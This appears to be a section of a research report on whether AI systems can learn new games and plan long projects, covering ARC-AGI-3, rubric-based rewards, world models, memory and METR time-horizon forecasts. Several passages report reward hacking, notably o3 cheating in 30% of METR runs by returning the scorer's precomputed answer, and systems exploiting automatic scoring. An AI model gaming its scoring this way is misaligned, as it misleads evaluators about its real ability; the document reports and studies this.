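Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University and one of Li's co-authors on GVGAI-LLM, argued with colleagues in 2026 that AI still cannot play a video game it has not seen before. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their case, which covers each of the main methods:

- Programs that learn by trial and error need millions of attempts and become specialists in the exact version they trained on. Changing the colours on the screen can be enough to defeat them.
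- Programs that search need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games do not provide.
- Language models play unfamiliar games badly, and their successes in famous games often depend on elaborate software written for that one game. They also have no good way to build up knowledge over a long period of play.

The team concludes that general game playing would probably require entirely new architectures and ways of learning. It proposes a demanding test in which a system must learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, with no earlier exposure to it and no mass simulation.

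The claim about trial and error still looks right. PPO's 16% average in Li's tests fits it, and neither Astra nor Sol learned these games by playing them millions of times. But the claim about search is now much weaker for games with simple rules, because a model that writes its own simulator does not need one from the game's publisher. Togelius and his colleagues came close to this point when they described programming as a kind of game, with clear rules and quick feedback, that AI has effectively mastered. A system that has mastered programming can use it to play other games, if it can work out what to program.

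The claim about language models and unfamiliar games no longer holds for short, turn-based puzzles. Astra played 55 of them at or above the human baseline with no game-specific software. A new architecture is also probably unnecessary, at least for games of this length, since two general settings nearly tripled Sol's score without changing the model. Summaries and retained reasoning are a crude way to accumulate knowledge, but they were enough for games that take people about ten minutes.

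No one appears to have published results from the proposed test, which would give a model of Astra's class tens of hours in a commercial game from an unfamiliar genre and compare its progress, hour by hour, with that of people new to the game. AI GameStore would be an easier intermediate test, with real-time games from many genres, but its published scores come from models that predate both Sol and Astra. Models of that earlier generation also scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3, so the 8.5% is a poor guide to how current systems would perform.

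For puzzles of this type, Astra also met the 2016 survey's ten-minute milestone for unfamiliar games, about two years before the median forecast of late 2028. ARC Prize's testers spent about ten minutes on each game, attempting about nine in a 90-minute session, and Astra needed fewer actions than they did. It is not known whether the milestone has been met for a game picked at random from a shop.

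### From ten-minute puzzles to long projects

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. It notes that its games have deterministic, closed-ended mechanics and goals. Both properties make planning easier than it would be in a long project.

In a deterministic game, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so one careful experiment settles a question. Outside games, one observation settles very little. If a removal firm is late for one job in five, a manager who watches it do three jobs has about an even chance of never seeing it late. She would need to watch ten jobs to have about a 90% chance of seeing the problem, but she will hire the firm only once. A system that learns rules quickly because each rule takes only one example may learn no faster than a person when each rule takes ten.

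A player of ARC-AGI-3 can also restart the current level. According to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026), a restart counts as one action. A failed plan therefore lowers the score somewhat but does no lasting damage. Computer-based projects often allow something similar, so ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to the second end point than to the third.

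Astra's ability to infer the games' hidden goals is progress beyond solving PDDL tasks. But these goals are easy to confirm, because the game moves to the next level as soon as the player achieves one. An office manager gets no such signal when she guesses correctly what the directors want. She has to ask them, and they may disagree with each other or change their minds once they see the building.

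Long commercial games test endurance, but they tend to let players recover from mistakes. A player who loses a battle in Pokémon returns to the last healing point with less money and tries again, and almost no decision in the first hour can ruin the game forty hours in. ARC-AGI-3 rewards precision, but only over short stretches. A long game that was new to the system and made early mistakes hard to recover from would test planning for real projects much better than either. Designers have made plenty of strategy games like this for people, and having the system play through a newly released one once, without reloading a saved position, would be a cheap test.

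## Judging whether the remaining obstacles need engineering or new ideas

An office move lacks the exact rules, clear signs of success and short time span that helped GPT-6 Astra in ARC-AGI-3. To plan one, a system has to learn good judgement without a score, predict how people and things will respond, decide how detailed its plan should be, and remember what it learns for months. Forecasters can use current trends to estimate how long it will take to overcome whichever of these obstacles need only engineering, but the trends are little help with any that need new ideas.

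### Training where nothing keeps score

Reinforcement learning can now improve language models, even though they could write countless different things, because they have already learned so much from text before this training starts. In *Screaming in a windowless van*, Brown reports a practitioner's view that reinforcement learning with neural networks has only ever worked where the possible situations and actions are tightly limited, as in simple video games. Language models show that this view is now too strong, but their training still needs some way to score attempts. Reasoning models learned mathematics and programming from programs that mark each attempt right or wrong, and nobody has such a program for planning an office move.

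Developers first got a score from human judgments. A reviewer picks the better of two answers, and a second network learns to predict these choices so that it can score millions more answers. The score measures what looks good to a reviewer, which may differ a lot from what works for a six-month plan.

Many developers now use a written marking scheme, called a rubric. Specialists list what a good answer must contain and how much each item matters, and a language model acts as the grader. If w is an item's weight and c is 1 when the answer satisfies it and 0 otherwise, then

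reward = Σ w · c / Σ w

Suppose a rubric for office moves has three items: the plan fits the budget (weight 5), it orders telephone lines three weeks ahead (weight 3), and it tells staff the date before they hear it elsewhere (weight 2). A plan that satisfies only the first two scores 8 out of 10. The grader can score thousands of plans a day without anyone moving an office. But if the rubric omits lifts, a plan that picks a building with broken lifts loses no points.

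AI graders have made the most progress with mathematical proofs, which have no single correct answer to compare against. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model to find faults in proofs, used another to check that the faults were real, and trained a third to write proofs that would pass both checks. In November 2025, DeepSeek reported that the system, DeepSeekMath-V2, scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human entrant scored 90. Proof is a favourable case because mathematicians nearly always agree on what counts as a gap.

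Experts agree much less about office work. In OpenAI's GDPval, a 2025 test made from real tasks in 44 occupations, experts compared pieces of work without knowing who had produced them. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, almost as often as the experts agreed with one another (71%). But because the experts often disagreed, a model trained on such scores would learn a fair amount of personal taste along with any skill.

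Training also encourages a model to exploit any gap between the score and the goal. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 tried to cheat in 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks. When asked to write a faster program, o3 once found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned it.

Developers also build practice environments, such as copies of accounting software filled with invented customers, where a program can check whether the system paid the right invoice. This works well for consequences the builder has programmed, but if the invented customers never get annoyed, the system can't learn from them to avoid annoying real ones.

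### Predicting the physical and social world

A planner that cannot practise on the real thing has to predict the results of its actions, and for this it needs a world model. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs, because he thinks language models are a dead end (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He told an audience in Seoul that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can do without training, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive in a few hours. He argues that language models do well at coding and mathematics because those are predictable, while most of the real world is not (The Korea Times, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*).

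The teenager has admittedly spent sixteen years watching things move before the first driving lesson. LeCun wants machines to get a similar start from video. His design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), has an encoder, E, that turns a scene into a hidden state, and a predictor, g, that estimates the next hidden state from the current one and an action. Training reduces

error = | g(E(scene now), action) − E(scene next) |

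JEPA compares hidden states, so it doesn't have to predict every pixel-level detail, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. EfficientZero used a similar comparison to learn Atari games from two hours of play. JEPA needs no reward, so it can learn from any video. However, the encoder could give every scene the same hidden state, which would make the error zero and the model useless. Training procedures guard against this, for example by computing the target with a slowly updated copy of the encoder.

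Meta tested the idea in June 2025 with V-JEPA 2. The model learned from more than a million hours of video, then from 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. To plan, it took a photograph of the desired result and searched for the actions whose predicted outcome came closest to it:

choose a₁ … aₙ to minimise | predicted state after a₁ … aₙ − E(goal photograph) |

The arm carried out the first action, then replanned from a new camera image. In two laboratories that were not in the training data, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and did the same with a box in 65%. Planning took 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a world model that generated video. The results depended on the camera's position, and the researchers had to supply photographs of the intermediate stages as well as the final one.

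Models that do generate video have improved quickly too. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, from August 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can explore, and keeps it consistent for a few minutes. Planning inside such models is still unreliable over longer tasks. Dreamer 4, which practised Minecraft only in its own simulation of the game, found a diamond in 0.7% of its attempts.

None of this helps much with predicting what the landlord will do. DeepMind said Genie 3 could not yet accurately simulate interactions between several independent characters. Language models are a more likely source of social predictions, since so much text is about people. Joon Sung Park and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and had a language model answer questions on their behalf. The model matched participants' survey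 answers 85% as well as the participants matched their own answers two weeks later. The comparable figure for their choices in economic games was 66%. A landlord is unlikely to sit for a two-hour interview, and a planner would need to predict how he acts when a richer tenant turns up.

### Choosing steps at the right level of detail

The photographs of intermediate stages supplied an important part of V-JEPA 2's planning. A task with twelve steps and ten options at each step has 10^12 possible sequences. If somebody divides the task into four stages of three steps and specifies what the situation should be after each stage, the planner has to consider only 1,000 sequences per stage, or 4,000 in total. This is called hierarchical planning, and the saving is much larger for longer tasks. It depends on choosing intermediate situations that are reachable and that fit together. An office manager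 planning a move, for example, divides the work badly by making "sign the lease" a stage before finding out whether the building can have enough telephone lines.

In a 2022 position paper, LeCun uses the example of a trip from New York to Paris. The traveller decides to fly, then to take a taxi to the airport, then to stand up and find the door, and leaves most of the small decisions until they come up rather than planning every muscle movement in advance. He argues that machines need to learn these levels of planning for themselves, and that nobody has shown how to do this in general.

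Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, explains what a good level of description looks like in Blocksworld. To put block x on block y, a planner needs to know only how many blocks are on top of each and a few yes-or-no facts. This description works whether there are five blocks or five hundred, but a researcher usually has to find it. Geffner considered learning such descriptions automatically an open problem.

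Developers now largely avoid the problem by having a language model divide the work in words. A lead model writes a plan and gives parts of it to other copies, called sub-agents, which can each do their part without reading everything else. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, described in January 2026 how it organised hundreds of agents to write a web browser. When all the agents had equal status, they avoided difficult tasks and spent much of their time waiting for one another. Cursor got better results when it made some agents planners, which could create further planners for parts of the project, and others workers. The agents wrote over a million lines of code in about a week, but outside programmers soon found that the published version did not compile and that it relied on existing libraries for important parts.

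In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic published a compiler that he had Claude write. It is better evidence because it had to pass an extensive set of existing tests. Sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about 100,000 lines for roughly $20,000, producing a compiler that could compile the Linux operating system. At one point all sixteen kept finding the same fault and overwriting each other's repairs. The agents could do the separate parts of the work, but Carlini had to work out how to divide this problem. He compiled most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, so that each copy could look for faults in a different set of files.

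An office move would rarely have an equivalent of GCC, an existing answer to test each part against. A lead agent can produce a sensible list of stages from text it has read, but it may not discover until month four that the stages conflict.

### Remembering and learning during a long project

A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns during a project has to fit into its context, the text it can take into account at once. If a manager reads and writes 20,000 words a day, a six-month move produces about 2.4 million words, or more than three million tokens. The largest context commonly available in early 2026 was one million tokens.

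Models have also become better at using a long context. In one test, MRCR, the model must reproduce the answer to a particular one of eight similar requests hidden in a long conversation. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% with a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out less than five months earlier. When even a long context is too short, the software summarises older material or lets the model keep notes in files. Crude methods like these made a large difference to Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.

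One weakness of notes is that the writer has to know what will matter later. If the landlord mentions in March that he dislikes builders, the remark may seem trivial until somebody wants to knock down a wall in July. Notes also preserve facts better than skill. A manager who has dealt with thirty suppliers can sense which promises to believe, but would struggle to write down how.

The alternative is to update the weights during the project, but new learning tends to damage old knowledge. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, an October 2025 paper from researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, measured this damage. After a model learned a set of new facts by the usual method, its score on unrelated questions dropped by 89%. When the researchers updated only the few parts of a memory layer that the new facts used most, the score dropped by 11%. The experiment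 used a small model and simple facts, and nobody appears to have published a similar result for a leading model that learned a job over several months.

### The argument from move 37

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaGo's creators, thinks present systems lack something more basic than memory. He has left Google DeepMind to start a company, and in autumn 2026 he wrote an essay for MIT Technology Review titled *Don't be fooled: LLMs don't reason*. It starts from move 37, which AlphaGo played because its search overrode its policy, the part of the system that resembled intuition.

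Graepel thinks a language model has only the intuition. When it reasons at length, the same network is still predicting the next token, and no independent mechanism tests those predictions. He also says that it has no explicit record of what it currently believes and how firmly, that it doesn't separate knowledge from the reasoning that uses it, and that its written reasoning may be made up afterwards. He would give a system a record of what it has confirmed, ruled out or left open, a little like AlphaGo's search tree. Language models would suggest what to do next, and an independent referee would judge how much uncertainty each step had removed.

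The Chinese technology publication 机器之心 (2026), in *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华*, also describes the argument that followed. David Duvenaud, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, objected that people have the same three defects. Graepel answered that people do reason badly on their own, but much better with pen and paper and the scientific method. Duvenaud replied that giving a language model similar tools should then be enough. This seems right, and it turns much of Graepel's conceptual obstacle into an engineering one.

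There is good evidence for parts of Graepel's description. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports a study in which 30% to 60% of the steps in models' written reasoning had almost no effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Language models playing four-in-a-row also looked less than two moves ahead. However, Astra wrote programs that simulated ARC-AGI-3's games, and a search can run on such a simulation. LeCun praised the essay and insisted that real reasoning has to involve search. A model that writes and runs a search program meets that requirement, whether or not the program counts as part of the model.

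Finding Move 37 also required exact rules, which Graepel acknowledges the open world does not supply. Suppose one unusual idea in 1,000 is excellent, and a flawed world model gives a high score to every excellent idea but also to one ordinary idea in 100. Among 1,000 unusual ideas, the excellent one and about ten others will score highly, so a surprising plan with a high score has only about a one-in-eleven chance of being good. More search would find more such plans without improving those odds. Better search would therefore help little in planning an office move until the model's predictions improve.

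### Learners and solvers

Geffner had described a similar division eight years earlier. A learner, such as a neural network trained on Atari games, gets its abilities from experience and then reacts quickly. A solver, such as a classical planner, works from a description of the problem, so it can handle a new problem without training but needs time to compute an answer. On Atari games, a simple search method called IW(1), which used the game's simulator and took about half a second per move, performed about as well with no training as DQN did after extensive training. IW(1) limits its search by keeping only situations in which something is true for the first time.

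AlphaZero combined learning and search by training its network to imitate its own search. Geffner thought general intelligence would need a broader combination, and three parts of it were missing: learning a model of the problem from experience, learning which variables matter, and learning abstract descriptions of fixed size. He also argued that neural networks could not replace solvers even in Blocksworld, because a network's input has a fixed size and a problem can have any number of blocks.

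Later results have weakened that last argument. Language models accept inputs of very different lengths, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the large Blocksworld tasks than a leading classical planner did. The three missing parts have also begun to appear in domains that code can describe. A language model that writes a simulator for a game from observations of it has learned a model and chosen the variables. Geffner was right that a combination would be valuable, but it took less new theory than his paper might suggest.

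Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* gives a small recent example, a program called AlexNot that solves puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle requires inferring the rule that changes one coloured grid into another. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the examples and uses no neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles at a cost of a few thousandths of a cent each. Combined with the neural program that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, better than either alone. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had already reached 84.6% on similar puzzles by February 2026 with far more computing power, so a clever combination can save a great deal of money but isn't the only way to get a high score.

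### Sutton and Silver's reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, would have predicted that result. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision kept building human knowledge of the problem into their systems. This helped for a while and then held progress back, until somebody applied search or learning on a much larger scale. On this view, Graepel, with his record of beliefs, and LeCun, with his separate modules, risk repeating that mistake, because they are again deciding how a machine should think.

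In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, expect imitation of human text to stop producing progress. They want agents to learn instead from long streams of their own actions and the results. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and generated 100 million more. Outside mathematics, the reward would come from measurements in the world, such as the user's heart rate and sleep for a health assistant. Another network would learn from the user's reactions how to combine the measurements. For an office move, it might combine cost, days of lost work and resignations, and change their weights when the directors complain.

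This proposal for the missing score is serious, but it suits some projects much better than others. A health assistant gets new measurements every night, while a single firm's office moves give a system almost nothing to learn from. Silver and Sutton answer that agents would also learn world models and plan with them, which brings back LeCun's problem of how to learn a good world model. A company that plans moves for thousands of firms could collect much more experience, although it would still have to wait months for each result.

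In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that today's language models imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions, and that learning continually would take a new design, although people often quote him in support of simply enlarging these models. LeCun told an audience in Paris a year later that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). The two disagree about how much structure to build into AI systems, but both expect new ideas to matter.

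In Go, extra computing power did little until programs had Monte Carlo tree search to make use of it, which also complicates the lesson. *The Bitter Lesson* covers seventy years of research but gives no date for any future advance, and its "ultimately" could mean 2029 or 2070. Built-in knowledge can still help in the meantime. *Limitations in Planning Ability in AlphaZero* found that a version trained on four-in-a-row played well but failed 93% of puzzles set in the same game. Adding a value function based on how people judge positions improved its accuracy by 15%, but most of the failures remained.

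### Three checks

Lists of failures cannot settle whether an obstacle needs new ideas. Marcus, in *LLM “reasoning” continues to be deeply flawed*, recommends a long list of reasoning errors compiled by researchers at Caltech and Stanford as a measure of how far there is to go. A similar list for formal planning would have been long in 2022, but reasoning models no longer make most of those errors. It is more useful to ask whether performance rises steadily under the same method, whether a working prototype exists in at least one domain, and whether people must design something new for each domain.

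The checks can mislead. Formal planning with hidden names would have failed the first check until just before o1-preview came out, so a failed check does not mean that a solution is decades away. Driverless cars passed the first two checks, but companies had to prepare each new area separately, and it took thirteen years for the cars to carry paying passengers. Passing two of the three checks therefore does not mean that the remaining work will be quick.

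Two of the four obstacles need splitting, because their parts give different answers:

| Obstacle | Steady rise under one method? | Prototype in one domain? | Fresh human design each time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal without a score | Yes, in computer-based work | Yes, mathematical proofs | Yes, but models can do some of it |
| World model: physical | Probably | Yes, simple robot-arm tasks | Yes, including cameras and intermediate goals |
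| World model: social | Not shown | Only for surveys and simple games | Unknown |
| Right level of detail | Yes, in software | Yes, large programs | Little in software, more elsewhere |
| Memory: notes and long context | Yes | Yes, ARC-AGI-3 | Very little |
| Memory: learning in the weights | Not shown for long projects | Small experiments | Unknown |

For work done on a computer, providing a training signal looks like an engineering problem. On GDPval, experts judged GPT-5's work at least as good as a professional's in 39% of comparisons and GPT-5.2's in 71%, with about four months between the two models. OpenAI does not publish its training methods, so it is partly an assumption that both models were trained the same way. Writing rubrics and environments for each kind of work takes the most effort. Dean reports that when DeepMind specialised AlphaGo's recipe for chip design, matrix multiplication,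 sorting and mathematics, the gains were 5% to 30% and each problem needed its own version. Language models have reduced this effort. Claude built AI GameStore's games in about half an hour each, and a model that can build a practice game can probably build a practice accounting system.

Dividing up a project also seems to need only engineering when the project is software. The prototypes are large, and tests reveal a bad division within hours. In an office move, a bad division may stay hidden until the furniture arrives. LeCun's claim that something is missing is hardest to dismiss here, because it isn't known whether a system can learn good divisions from such slow feedback.

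Whether memory needs new ideas depends largely on whether notes are enough. Notes work across many games without redesign, and they may be enough for a project lasting a few weeks. If longer projects require skills that people cannot write down, the model will have to learn them by updating its weights, and the evidence for that is still limited to a handful of small experiments. A human manager who joins halfway through a move also relies on files and a briefing, so notes may be enough for longer projects than the critics expect.

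The evidence is weakest for the social world model, which is the strongest reason to treat the third end point separately from the second. Predicting how a landlord will respond may require a new idea, or it may need only a language model with enough records of negotiations and their outcomes. A fair test would ask a system and several experienced managers to predict the other side's response before each letter goes out. The system would not need to be right very often, because the managers will frequently be wrong too and the third end point requires only that it plan as well as they do. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a project lasting months.

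## Extrapolating from the length of tasks that systems complete

The second end point, completing computer-based projects that take weeks or more, is the easiest to forecast by extending a trend, because most of the obstacles look like engineering problems. Forecasters usually extend a trend from METR, the organisation that caught o3 cheating. Since March 2025, METR has published estimates of each leading AI system's "time horizon", the length of the longest task the system can complete, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it.

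AI systems quickly master most tests. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, researchers then write a harder test, whose scores they can't compare with the old ones. Measuring every task by how long it takes a human puts easy and hard tests on one scale, so a single trend line can cover systems from 2019 to 2026.

### How METR measures a time horizon

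METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest are single steps that take a developer a few seconds, and the longest take more than a working day. Time Horizon 1.1, which METR (2026) introduced in January, has 228 tasks.

To find out how long each task takes, METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to attempt it as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which for one hour and four hours would be two hours. For tasks without reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an AI system attempts each task six times, and software scores the attempts. METR then fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

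P(success) = σ(b · log₂(h / t))

t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. As before, σ turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the probability of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives a probability of 80%.

For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours and the 80% horizon was about 3.1 hours. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours, b is about 0.59, and the curve predicts that the model succeeds at 91% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 80-hour tasks. The hours describe how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them, since AI systems are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete.

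METR wants tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as debugging a system in which each repair exposes a new fault. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems would not count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them separately. This requirement makes the time horizon a reasonable, though indirect, measure of planning.

### Three doubling times

The 50% horizon has risen quickly:

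| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
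| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting in March 2026, after publishing the values for the first five models. The correction barely changed the trend. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its figures from METR's current data file, lists Opus 4.5 at about 4.9 hours.

The estimated doubling time depends on the start date of the trend line. METR found that the time horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The estimate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, instead of 89.

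Other forecasters have settled on figures in between. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that two members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. Four months is a sensible central figure, because the 89-day estimate is based on only two years of models and the 196-day estimate includes several years before reasoning models existed.

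Each doubling of task length may not represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. He found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

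Some of the growth in 2023 and 2024 was therefore easy to achieve. But the fast pace continued after models' horizons had passed 30 minutes. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, released a year apart, the horizon rose from one hour to about twelve, doubling every 102 days. Because the value for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, the true doubling time could be between about 60 and 150 days. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's own staff have urged people not to read too much into the latest values.

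### From 16 hours to a working year

A person working full time puts in about 2,000 hours a year. To estimate when a system will complete tasks that long, a forecaster counts the doublings and multiplies by the time each one takes:

time needed = log₂(target length / current horizon) × doubling time

2,000 hours is 125 times 16 hours, or 7.0 doublings. But the second end point requires 80% success, so the 80% horizon, 3.1 hours, is the better starting point. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes 9.3 doublings.

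| Success rate | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.7 years (late 2027) | 2.3 years (mid-2028) | 3.7 years (late 2029) |
| 80% | 2.3 years (mid-2028) | 3.1 years (spring 2029) | 5.0 years (spring 2031) |

The end point begins at projects of a few weeks, so a year-long task is a demanding target. Two weeks of work is 80 hours, which is only 4.7 doublings above 3.1 hours. At the three rates, a system would reach 80-hour tasks 1.1, 1.6 or 2.5 years after March 2026, which is between spring 2027 and autumn 2028.

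Changing the horizon that a milestone is assumed to require can shift a forecast as much as new evidence does. Kokotajlo had assumed that a company could replace all its programmers once systems had an 80% horizon of three years. After seeing Opus 4.6, he cut this to one year, which helped move his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

### Ord's constant failure rate

Some work needs more than 80% reliability, especially if nobody will check it. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to estimate horizons at other success rates. He assumed that a system has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every second. If a system has a 50% chance of getting through 16 hours of work, it has a 25% chance of getting through 32. In general,

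P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

and solving for the task length at which the success rate is p gives

horizon at p = h · ln p / ln 0.5

For a 99% success rate, the two logarithms are −0.01005 and −0.693, so the horizon is 1.45% of 16 hours, or about 14 minutes. Reaching 2,000-hour tasks from there would take 13.1 doublings, or 3.2, 4.4 or 7.0 years at the three rates. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% makes the horizon about 70 times shorter but delays the date by only 1.5 to 3.3 years.

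The model is already somewhat too optimistic, predicting an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours for Mythos Preview when the measured figure is 3.1. Extending METR's curve to 99% gives a horizon of about four minutes instead of Ord's 14, but using it adds less than a year to any of the dates. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

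GPT-5's results suggest that many of its failures are not random. In six attempts at each task that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its mistakes came at random, it would very rarely get the same result six times in a row on a task of that length. Some tasks evidently contain something that GPT-5 cannot do, so running it again doesn't help as it would with random mistakes. This pattern could also benefit employers, who can safely use a system for the kinds of work it always completes, even if its average success rate is low.

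### Cotra's forecast and its revision

Even a careful extrapolation can go badly wrong. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

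Opus 4.6 came out in February with a horizon of about 12 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, it solved 14 at least some of the time, including four reliably. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, published on 5 March, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. The revision is large but plausible. From 12 hours in February, the horizon would reach about 75 hours by the end of December if it doubled every four months, and about 145 if it doubled every 89 days.

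Extrapolation can also overestimate the pace of progress. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls that there had been reasonable arguments for expecting an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours on METR's original tasks. Systems reached eight hours about six months later, so even this error was small compared with the ones people made about chess.

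Cotra also doubts that the trend needs to continue to 2,000 hours. Debugging one failing test is almost impossible to divide among several people, because each step depends on everything before it. A month-long project is much easier to divide, and companies always divide projects that take years. If most long projects consist of tasks lasting a few weeks, a system that reliably completes 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some copies acting as managers and others as workers.

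She thinks this probably won't work completely, since people on a project benefit from a shared understanding that the written records don't contain. Dividing a six-month project precisely enough for workers without that understanding might take two months. Carlini's compiler supports her caution, since he had to work out himself how to divide the repairs among the copies of Claude. Still, two months is about 330 hours, which is 2.6 doublings short of a working year. If Cotra is right, the dates in the table for year-long projects move earlier by between seven months and a year and a half.

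### Few long tasks, and clean ones

The extrapolation starts where METR's test is weakest. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the January set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more. METR has timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

Errors in the human times affect the doubling time only if they vary with task length. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would halve, and all the dates would come one doubling time later. But if the experts' guesses for the longest tasks were twice too long and the measured times for shorter tasks were right, the horizon would rise from one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to six for Opus 4.6. The doubling time would then be 141 days instead of 102, and part of the recent acceleration would be due to bad guesses.

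The people METR timed may not be typical either. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that they were a small, biased sample of METR's peers. METR acknowledges that they lacked the context people have in their own jobs, and so probably took longer than an expert normally would. Naam's November 2026 critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times faster. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus rejects the premise that human time measures difficulty at all, and objects to using a 50% success rate as the standard. Fithian's flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes partly supports Marcus, but human time predicted difficulty fairly well outside that range.

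A more serious problem for this forecast is that the tasks are so clean, with clear instructions and results that software can score. Witkin lists other differences from real work that METR itself pointed out: no task involves dealing with other agents, few require care with a limited resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the work was scored as a whole instead of by automatic tests. The second end point is closer to scoring the work as a whole, because it requires work that passes the checks a person's work would face.

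Systems can also cheat when tasks are scored automatically. METR uses language models and keyword searches to flag attempts that may have exploited the scoring software, and several people review each flagged attempt. In January it changed or removed tasks that were too easy to cheat on. Longer tasks give systems more ways to cheat and reviewers more to read, so the error from cheating will probably grow with the time horizon.

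In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns in its title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems for METR's staff to use, but the staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

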